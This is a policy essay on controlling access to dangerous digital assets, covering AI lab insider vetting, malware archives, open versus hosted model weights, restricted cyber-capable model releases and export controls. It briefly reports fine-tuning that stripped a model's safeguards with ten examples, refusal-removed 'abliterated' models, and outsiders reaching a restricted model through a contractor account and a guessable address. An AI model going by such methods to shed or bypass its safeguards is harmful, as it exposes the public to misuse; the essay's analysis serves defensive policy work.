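Tools that search a company's files need the same access limits as the files themselves. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, his home country. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade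 secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said that AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can access.

A company can also reduce the number of people who can copy its model weights, since most researchers need to run a model but don't need the file itself. If only 50 people can copy the weights, the company can vet each of them thoroughly. Restricting access in this way works less well for research methods.

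After hiring, an insider-risk team watches for signs of trouble. Thiergart and colleagues want it to include staff from information security, physical security, personnel, legal and human resources, because different departments see different warning signs. Security staff might see in a log that an engineer has opened unusual files, while only the engineer's manager knows about a bitter dispute over promotion. The team needs the power to suspend access quickly. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, according to Constantin, and OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI also trains staff with invented scenarios, including one about a spy who brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee.

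The SL5 draft combines these measures in its five sensitivity levels for staff. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's long questionnaire for clearance applicants. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the person and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they must accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

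### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues consider this vetting the closest private companies can get to a government clearance, but they leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. A company that calls an applicant's references still cannot search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy service. A leading state could also invent a convincing past for an agent, or pressure an honest employee through relatives abroad.

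In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at how the government might help. They held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, asking which security measures were hardest for companies and where government support would be most valuable. They recommend government help with vetting but do not attribute any view on it to an interviewee. Their vetting options draw on existing programmes and published sources, so they aren't evidence of what the industry wants.

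They describe three options. First, the government could extend full clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, which would exclude anyone who isn't a US citizen. Second, it could run selected checks, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence, and leave the company to decide whether to hire. These checks could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority. Third, companies could submit names to the government and receive a pass or fail. Chemical plants used to check staff against a terrorism watchlist in much this way, and the programme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. That figure is weak evidence of how well the checks worked without the number of people screened or wrongly flagged.

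The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as something the partnerships might include. It created no new authority for background checks and did not oblige any company to take part.

Access to government records would probably make private vetting better at finding foreign agents, but it would help less against an employee who turns against the company years later. For SL5, limiting what any one vetted person can do alone may therefore matter more than better vetting.

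### Why most alarms are false

Malicious insiders are rare, so even an accurate screen flags mostly honest people. If one of 1,000 staff is malicious, a screen that catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would flag about 50 honest people and at most one malicious one. These figures are illustrative, and real screens may be much less accurate.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
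| Malicious (1 person) | 0.9 on average | 0.1 on average |
| Honest (999 people) | About 50 | About 949 |

The company gets about 50 false alarms and at most one true one. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.95), or about 1.8%. A screen that caught every malicious person would raise that chance only to about 2%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the screen wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest staff instead of 5%, the chance would rise to about 15%.

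If everyone flagged took a second, independent check of the same accuracy, two or three honest people would still be flagged, and each person flagged twice would have about a one in four chance of being malicious. But the malicious person would also get a second chance to pass, so the company's chance of catching them would fall from 90% to 81%.

Restricting access reduces the number of false alarms. If 50 people can copy the weights, the first screen would produce two or three, few enough to investigate carefully. Each flag would be no more reliable than before, unless spies try harder to get into that group, which they probably do. Continued monitoring adds more false alarms. If a yearly check flagged 5% of honest staff at random each time, about 23% of them would have had at least one false alarm after five years.

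Nobody knows the detection rate for any of these systems, because insiders who are never caught don't appear in the statistics. Mitch and colleagues warn that databases may be out of date, and that many checks look for terrorism or espionage and miss people who are careless or want money. A company should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. It can suspend access briefly, as nuclear programmes do, without assuming the person has done anything wrong.

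### Nationality, talent and open research

Critics object that vetting easily becomes discrimination by nationality. The select agent rules bar some people for their citizenship alone, and clearances exclude nearly all foreigners. Citizenship is also a poor guide to risk. The person who stole from the CIA was American, and so was Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia and sentenced to 42 months in prison.

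Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes looking at contacts and conduct instead. US arms export rules are already a model for this. In some cases they let a company screen foreign employees for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. This is fairer than a ban, but it still falls more heavily on immigrants. For example, a researcher from China would attract attention by visiting her parents every year.

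Losing those researchers would harm AI research in the United States, where about 70% of leading AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to figures in the same article. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign staff, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Under the article's proposal, the depth of vetting would match the harm that a person's access could cause. Most staff would face only a check of their immigration status and a search of watchlists, while the few who can move weights or switch off a model's safeguards would be vetted most closely.

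State law limits how companies may vet people. In California, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone generally has to explain the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want to show a suspected spy its assessment. The disclosure rule also protects honest applicants, who can correct a mistake only if they know about it. Going by the illustrative figures above, most people flagged would be honest. If the government kept the sensitive details and gave companies only a recommendation, as the article suggests, applicants would need some other way to appeal.

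Vetting and monitoring may also discourage research. AI companies have kept a fairly open culture because it attracts staff and helps ideas spread. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for allegedly mishandling confidential information, and that the firings raised questions about independent testing and oversight. In an access log, an employee gathering evidence of a danger may look much like one preparing to steal. A company can reduce the problem by monitoring the weights closely and ordinary research lightly, and by giving staff a protected way to raise concerns with someone outside the insider-risk team.

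## Giving outsiders access

Most people who need an archive's material don't work there, so the archive knows much less about them than about its own staff. A student, a rival antivirus company and a bank's security team may all have good reasons to ask for a malware sample. The archive has to decide who gets access, what they may do with the material, and whether they need a copy or only an answer to a question about it.

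### Access rules in malware archives

Some archives admit almost everyone. MalShare gives anyone who registers a free key to its whole collection. Its founder, Cutler, said in *Malshare*, a 2022 conference talk, that the archive had 27,049 users and cost about $125 a month to run. Visitors to vx-underground apparently don't need to register. Zeltser's *Free Malware Sample Sources for Researchers* marks the archives that require registration, and vx-underground is not among them. Its founder told Smilyanets, in *How vx-underground is building a hacker's dream library*, that it held close to 35 million samples. vx-underground also has a separate collection of malware source code, *MalwareSourceCode*, which comes with a disclaimer of liability for any damage.

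Other archives check who is requesting access. At VirusShare, an administrator reads each emailed request and decides whether to send an invitation. Malpedia, a "trust group" run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, requires members to find someone to vouch for them. VirusTotal, a Google service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus scanners, lets paying customers download files.

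| Archive | Who can download samples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MalShare | Anyone who registers | 2,000 requests a day, or more on request |
| vx-underground | Anyone | Users accept the risk |
| VirusShare | People the administrator invites | No scraping or excessive downloading; the administrator can withdraw access at any time |
| Malpedia | People with someone to vouch for them | Members may pass non-public material only to people in their own organisation and its clients who need it |
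| VirusTotal | Paying customers | Use only to protect the customer's own business |

Malpedia's rule gives sponsors a reason to choose carefully, because a member's misconduct may count against whoever vouched for them. Fraunhofer FKIE also logs the username and network address behind every request. Vouching costs much less than a background check and can draw on more personal knowledge, since a sponsor has usually worked with the newcomer. However, it favours people who already have contacts. A student at a university with no malware researchers may know nobody who could vouch for them.

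Free users of VirusTotal can see a file's scan results, with a limit of 500 requests a day and four a minute. VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API* lists downloading the file itself among the paid features. Scan results are enough for the many defenders who only want to know whether a file on their network is malicious.

Several of these conditions have little to do with danger. MalShare's daily limit protects its single server, and Cutler said he didn't mind when users created extra keys to get around it. In 2016 VirusTotal began requiring security companies to add their own scanners to its public site if they wanted other scanners' results (The Register, 2016). The rule was aimed at companies that used the shared data without contributing. A high price doesn't keep out criminals either, since a successful ransomware gang can afford a subscription more easily than a student can.

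Access rules also affect the people who supply samples. VirusTotal's *Terms of Service* (2021) said the service would share every upload with its partners immediately, and warned users in capital letters not to send anything they wanted to keep private. An employee who uploads a suspicious document to check it may therefore be giving a confidential file to dozens of companies. Cutler said MalShare had received only one removal request in about ten years, for what he thought were a company's meeting notes.

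### Whether open malware archives help attackers

Supporters of open archives argue that defenders and students need samples, and that attackers already have them. There is good evidence for the first claim. Cutler started MalShare because he was leaving a job and feared losing the VirusTotal access that came with it. He said that many of his users were university students, including many in the Middle East and China, and that security companies had built MalShare into their tools. University of the Pacific's *Malware Samples for Students* directs students to VirusShare and similar archives. None of this measures how much open archives improve defences, but people would find it hard to learn the work without practising on real samples.

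The claim that attackers already have the samples is true of most files in these archives, because they were found on a victim's machine and so at least one attacker had them first. The claim is weaker for attackers who couldn't have written the program themselves. The founder of vx-underground told Smilyanets that the group had hesitated over ransomware source code because it didn't want to help amateur criminals. He thought that such code ended up on Telegram and criminal forums nine times out of ten anyway, so withholding it mostly hurt researchers. That is one person's estimate, and in the remaining tenth of cases an open archive might be the amateur's easiest source.

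When MalShare started, it posted each day's samples as one large file. After about a week, someone wrote a malicious program that fetched one of these files, which made the archive a free host for the attack. Cutler said the episode had "smacked me in the face", because critics had predicted it. MalShare changed how it delivered files and stayed open. An archive can prevent this abuse of its delivery method by putting samples in password-protected zip files, which a victim's machine won't open by itself.

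Critics also warned Cutler that an open archive would show attackers how much defenders could detect. A spy agency that finds its new program in a public collection learns that someone has detected it, and can replace it before investigators trace the other victims. This is a good reason to delay publishing new samples but a poor one to restrict access to old ones.

An archive can restrict access only if it can tell who is asking, and Cutler's experience suggests that an email exchange is a weak test. In July 2018 he received a request from someone who appeared to be a researcher he had known for most of a decade, and he sent the samples. Days later the real researcher told Cutler that he hadn't sent the request. The impostor had been registering on sites under the researcher's name to get special access. An archive that admits people by invitation can make the same mistake, and may trust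 an impostor more once they are in. abuse.ch, which runs the MalwareBazaar archive, admits only users who have completed its authentication process, according to its *Terms of Use*. Authentication makes it easier to trace and block an abuser, though it doesn't reveal what someone intends.

The case for open access is stronger for ordinary malware samples. Scanners recognise most of them, many copies exist, and open access most benefits people with the least money and the fewest contacts. This argument doesn't apply to an exploit for an unpatched flaw or a program that only its author holds, because an archive that shared these could give attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

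### Copies and queries

An AI developer can also either give outsiders a copy of a model's weights or let them query the model over the internet. Anyone who receives the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and pass it on. If the developer only answers queries, the model runs on the developer's computers and the user receives only the reply. The developer can check both prompt and reply with a classifier, a smaller program that looks for signs of misuse. The developer can also keep records, limit the rate of use and close the user's account.

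When Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023, it tried to control who had copies. Researchers had to apply, and those Meta approved case by case received the weights under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't remove the ones people had already downloaded.

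Meta's plan depended on every recipient keeping the file safe. If each of 1,000 approved researchers had a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 50 recipients, it would be about 5%. Better vetting lowers each person's chance of leaking the file, but a single leak still releases the model to everyone.

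The leak is weaker evidence about harm. LLaMA was far less capable than the models of 2026, and researchers and hobbyists used the leaked weights in many harmless ways. In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Query access can also be misused, but the developer can usually stop the misuse. An intruder who takes over an account leaves a record and can use the model only until someone closes the account. Some developers also let customers retrain a model on the developer's computers, which carries some of the same risk as giving them a copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could have withdrawn the service or screened those examples, whereas nobody can screen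 what someone does with a downloaded model.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. It let selected organisations query the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

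Members were to use the model for defensive security work and pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards these costs and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Organisations couldn't sign up on their own through a cloud provider. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), from AWS, said AWS staff would contact organisations on the approved list. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure, which explains why it restricted access but also promotes the product.

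The contracts also restricted what members could tell others about the flaws they found. Anthropic later softened this restriction, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. One critic had argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk. Keeping a flaw secret is useful until the software maker has fixed it, because a public warning also informs attackers. But a contract that stops members from privately warning the maker, or other users at risk, would defeat the purpose of giving defenders a head start.

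Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had begun using Mythos without permission on the day it was announced. The group collected information about unreleased models. According to excerpts of the article reposted on Slashdot, one member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and so already had permission to use some of them. The group guessed where Mythos was on the network from the format of Anthropic's earlier addresses, which a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, had exposed.

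The group had reportedly used Mythos regularly since then and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Bloomberg's source said the members hadn't given Mythos any cybersecurity tasks and had asked for things like simple websites, partly to avoid detection. The source appears to be the contractor's worker, who had an interest in making the episode sound harmless. Bloomberg also saw documentation of the access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond a vendor's environment or affected its own systems.

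The group did not need much skill. As described, the contractor's account could open a model that the worker had no reason to use, and only a guessable address hid it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributed the weakness to relying on vendors' environments instead of technical controls. Requiring a separate permission for each model would probably have stopped the group, even though it had the address. Anthropic could have had this problem even if it had vetted the approved organisations perfectly, because the intruders came in through a company that was helping it test models.

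But nobody reported that the group had copied the weights. Anthropic could close the account, change the address and examine what the group had asked, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. The weak point is detection, because the group apparently used the model for two weeks and a journalist made it public.

### Vetted access for cyber defenders

When Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. In June 2026 it addressed this by announcing one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked or limited risky work, and Claude Mythos 5 was for vetted users. The US export directive interrupted access to both that month.

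Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. The vetting therefore determines which safeguards apply to an account but does not protect the weights. Anyone who stole the weights behind the public version would also have the restricted one.

From August 2026, Anthropic also offered business customers a narrower service that uses Mythos 5 to scan their own code for flaws and suggest repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Customers who can only request a scan have fewer ways to misuse the model than those who can type any instruction. The service still has to establish that the code belongs to the customer, because a list of flaws in someone else's software is useful to an attacker. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was focusing fuller access,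 through Glasswing, on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and moved Glasswing's members to the Specialized Access tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Businesses that use its programming interface or its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while subscribers to smaller plans can apply for Defense Access. The public models will review code and patch known flaws without enrolment in the programme, but applicants may need it to confirm that an exploit works or to test a client's defences by attacking them with permission.

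By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and replies for 30 days to look for misuse. Some security teams object because their prompts describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems, and a store of such prompts would be a valuable target. Anthropic plans to let them keep the data on their own machines and run automated monitoring there. Until that is ready, eligible customers with an existing agreement that Anthropic retains nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. If one of those accounts is misused, Anthropic will have much less data to examine.

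OpenAI has its own vetted programme, trusted access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyber risk, and the company applied stricter limits to it. OpenAI reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the company planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

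Both companies have difficulty judging applicants because a defender testing an exploit and an attacker preparing one may type identical prompts, which a classifier can't tell apart by the text alone. Vetting adds information about who is asking and whose systems they are responsible for, but it can't show what a colleague, contractor or intruder will do with an approved user's account.

### Biological tools

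Developers of biological AI mostly haven't restricted access to the tools that would be easiest to misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The analysts examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. They also found no correlation between how easily a tool could be misused and how easily people could get it. If developers had restricted tools according to risk, the more dangerous ones should have been harder to get.

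The makers of Evo 2, a published model that predicts and generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained the model on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Filtering made the dangerous ability harder to obtain, but it couldn't prevent someone with the weights and the missing data from adding it.

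Managed access lets outsiders use a model while the developer keeps the weights. Researchers can apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for biological capabilities that the public models restrict. The safeguards on the public version seem to hinder ordinary scientists little. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported 74.6% for the public Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. One benchmark can't show how often the safeguards obstruct virologists, whose legitimate work is much closer to what the safeguards block.

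How much restricting a model protects the public depends on what users could do with its answers. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 AI models didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The effect was much larger in a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, where novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A lack of laboratory skill therefore still limited novices, at least with the mid-2025 models.

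A programme for verified life scientists admits people who already have training, equipment and a plausible reason to ask dangerous questions. A malicious one could therefore do more with the answers than a novice could. Chan and colleagues single out insiders because insiders can bypass verification and monitoring. Verifying that someone works at a real laboratory reduces the number of strangers with access, but it does little to identify the rare scientist who means harm, so a developer still needs to monitor how approved accounts use the model.

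### The dispute over openness

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open-weight models, CBS News reported. The companies accepted that the risks were real but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Their best example is Hugging Face, which turned to open models to investigate its own break-in after closed ones refused to help. Vetted access might have met the same need if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, but a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved.

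Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make that work harder. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run open ones.

Restricting access also gives a few companies power over others. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and both received Mythos Preview while most of their smaller competitors waited. Even if Anthropic chose its partners purely for the number of people they protect, it gave them a commercial advantage. Publishing the selection criteria and letting companies appeal a refusal would reduce this problem without releasing any weights. Widening access quickly would also help, and access did widen between April and October.

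Gomes's objection is about countries more than companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and by one estimate the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. Most governments can't train a leading model, so they can either rent one from a foreign company or adapt one whose weights are public. Gomes argues that if rich countries restrict open weights and offer no supervised alternative, users will move to unapproved tools, offshore providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can monitor them.

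The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools. These suggest that people evade chip controls and workplace rules, but neither measures what happens when a developer keeps a model's weights private. Gomes proposes building safeguards into hardware so that others can verify what a chip is running. Even if this works, replacing existing chips would take years, and people can already run small models on ordinary computers.

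Nobody can recall published weights, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model in stages, and only as evidence accumulates that its risks are manageable. It argues that licences are no substitute because they are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. People also routinely remove the refusals from published models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated".

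The developer of a closed model can at least see misuse and respond. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts. The safeguards hadn't prevented the misuse, but with a downloaded model the developer would probably never have known.

The strength of the argument from irreversibility depends on which models are already available. Waiting is sensible when the risk is uncertain and the model is well ahead of the open ones. But if an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another adds little safety and still deprives defenders of its use. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models were about five to 22 months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says that its open model Kimi K3 still trails the leading models overall but did better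 than Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

A restricted release therefore gives defenders months to prepare, perhaps fewer for some abilities. This delay helps a good deal if software makers use it to repair the flaws the restricted model finds and users install the repairs. It helps less in biology, because a vaccine or a new screening system usually takes longer to build than a software patch. This makes the case for keeping weights closed strongest for models that could help design a pathogen, although many potentially dangerous specialist tools are already open.

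## Transfers between institutions and across borders

An archive cannot monitor how a receiver uses a copy the way a developer can monitor queries to a model it hosts. It therefore relies mostly on checking the receiver and obtaining promises before it sends the copy. US agencies approve each shipment of a dangerous pathogen and review many requests for nuclear software, while antivirus companies exchange malware under private agreements. Export law may also apply when code crosses a border, and since 2013 governments have tried to extend it to hacking tools and then to AI models.

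### A shipment of anthrax

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had made up. The supplier became suspicious only when Harris called to complain about slow delivery. Congress passed a law the next year to control such shipments, and the current rules for select agents developed from that law.

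To get a strain of anthrax from another laboratory, a university describes what it wants on a federal form, and the sender adds its own details. CDC or APHIS then checks that the university's registration covers anthrax and that the sender may lawfully supply it, a check Harris would have failed.

Approval lasts 30 days and lapses immediately if the facts behind it change, such as when a laboratory loses its registration. A person with FBI clearance packs the vial. The university must report its arrival within two business days, and must alert the agency immediately if the package leaks or is more than 48 hours late. A theft in transit should therefore be discovered within days. After delivery, the university may grow more of the strain, but it must vet everyone with access and file a new form before transferring any.

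These steps protect only material that the sender recognises as dangerous. For about a decade, the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out anthrax that its staff believed they had killed with radiation, and dead spores need no transfer approval. In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of the samples, and investigators eventually traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories. Staff at a code archive could make the same mistake with a supposedly disabled virus, or a model trained to forget a dangerous skill. They should test whether the virus is disabled or the skill is gone before they apply looser rules.

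Approving the receiver in advance would work as well for code as for anthrax. Confirming receipt is less useful for code, because a file copied in transit still arrives on time. Encryption has to protect against that kind of theft instead.

### A reactor code from Oak Ridge

A doctoral student who wants MCNP, the particle simulation program that RSICC distributes from Oak Ridge, has to apply by name and state their citizenship, university and intended use. This leaves a record of who has the program.

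RSICC licenses code to individuals, so each user needs a separate licence even if their department already has copies. A university-wide licence would reduce paperwork, but RSICC would no longer know who used the code, and a foreign visitor could start using it without any review.

The export review determines whether the student may have this version. It can matter even if the student lives in Tennessee, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to their home country (a "deemed export"). Source code gets closer scrutiny than the ready-to-run program because a user can study its methods and alter them.

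Once the student has installed MCNP, the licence forbids sharing it, but RSICC cannot see what happens on the student's computer or count the copies people make. It therefore relies on the threat of prosecution to deter sharing. In 2017 Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer, received a two-year sentence for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without US permission. That help included checking the company's reactor codes, so the law covers expertise as well as files.

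Refusing someone access to MCNP is less of a restriction than it once was, because anyone can download OpenMC, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and simulates many of the same processes. However, MCNP has been tested against experiments for decades, which a designer would value.

### A malware sample between antivirus firms

Antivirus companies have exchanged samples since the 1990s, at first through researchers who knew one another personally. Two companies first agree on what each may do with the files, which is usually to use them for protection but not pass them on. They also exchange encryption keys, preferably through a channel they already trust. An email address is not enough to confirm who is asking for samples, since Cutler's impostor obtained some from MalShare under another researcher's name.

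The sender sends a list of its files' hashes, and the receiver asks only for the files it lacks. This greatly reduces traffic, since the hashes of 35 million samples fill about 1.1 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, while the samples would fill 35 terabytes if they averaged a megabyte. The sender puts the requested files in an archive that only the receiver's key can open, which protects them from interception and stops mail servers from deleting them as viruses. After opening the archive, the receiver recomputes each hash to confirm that the file arrived unchanged.

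A matching hash doesn't show that a file is malicious, so a receiver has to analyse the file itself and not just copy the sender's verdict. In an experiment that became public in 2010, the Russian company Kaspersky labelled ten harmless files as malware and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other companies were also flagging the files. Reuters reported in 2015 that two former employees accused Kaspersky of later using similar tricks to sabotage competitors, which the company denied.

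No government approves these exchanges of malware samples, and the volume would make individual approval impractical. AV-TEST, a German testing laboratory, registers about 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. If each approval took one minute, a day's programs would take more than 900 people working eight-hour shifts. Some groups require their members to share samples. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which four American security companies formed in 2014, initially required each member to contribute at least 1,000 new samples a day.

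Every partner that receives a copy becomes another archive with its own staff and weaknesses, and the sender usually can't check whether the partner keeps its promises. That risk is reasonable for ordinary samples but not for an unpatched exploit.

### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. It isn't a treaty, so each member has to put the common list into its own law. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software", after reports that European companies such as Hacking Team had sold spyware to repressive governments.

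Under the definition, intrusion software avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections. It must also take or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. The entry controls the products that create, deliver or command this software, and the technology for developing it. It doesn't control the software itself, because that would make a traveller with an infected laptop an exporter.

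Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign company has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Publishing the details would avoid the need for a licence, because export rules exempt published information, but attackers would learn of the flaw before the company had a fix ready. The control therefore discouraged researchers from reporting flaws privately, which was the more responsible choice.

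The US proposal of May 2015 made these fears worse. It did not exempt defensive work, and it set a policy of refusing by default to license exports of products with zero-day capabilities. Google said it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Later that year, HP pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal risk. The Commerce Department received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile, and did not adopt the proposal.

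In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The United States waited for this change before bringing its own rule into force in March 2022. The rule's licence exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports", or ACE, lets companies send most of the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. ACE excludes embargoed countries and most government customers in countries such as China and Russia. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer without its owner's permission. Microsoft complained that researchers would still have to find out whether a foreign colleague worked for a government, but the Commerce Department kept that restriction.

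The evidence that the export control restrains spyware sellers is mixed. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked documents had exposed many of the company's customers. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. A licensing rule helps most where a government is willing to refuse licences to its own companies. It also allows prosecutors to bring charges when those companies export without applying for one.

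### The rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first US export control specifically for AI model weights, classified as ECCN 4E091. It covered models whose training took at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that BIS believed no existing model met the conditions.

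A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

Exporting covered weights would have required a licence for every destination, with a presumption of refusal outside a list of favoured countries. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. So if a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule would no longer cover closed models below that figure. The second exemption makes sense if a buyer can get an equally good model for free. But operations are a rough measure of ability, and a smaller model with special training in hacking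 could be more dangerous than a larger general one.

Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department called the original policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The original rule remained in the regulations.

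BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the export classification for the weights of advanced AI models, on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The replacement rule focuses on chips, and requires a licence to export advanced ones to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The United States now has no export classification specifically for such weights, though BIS can still require an individual company to get a licence by sending it a letter.

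### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department had already used such a letter in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on its own staff. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland of Bloomberg, described the order as a requirement to obtain US permission before giving any foreign national access.

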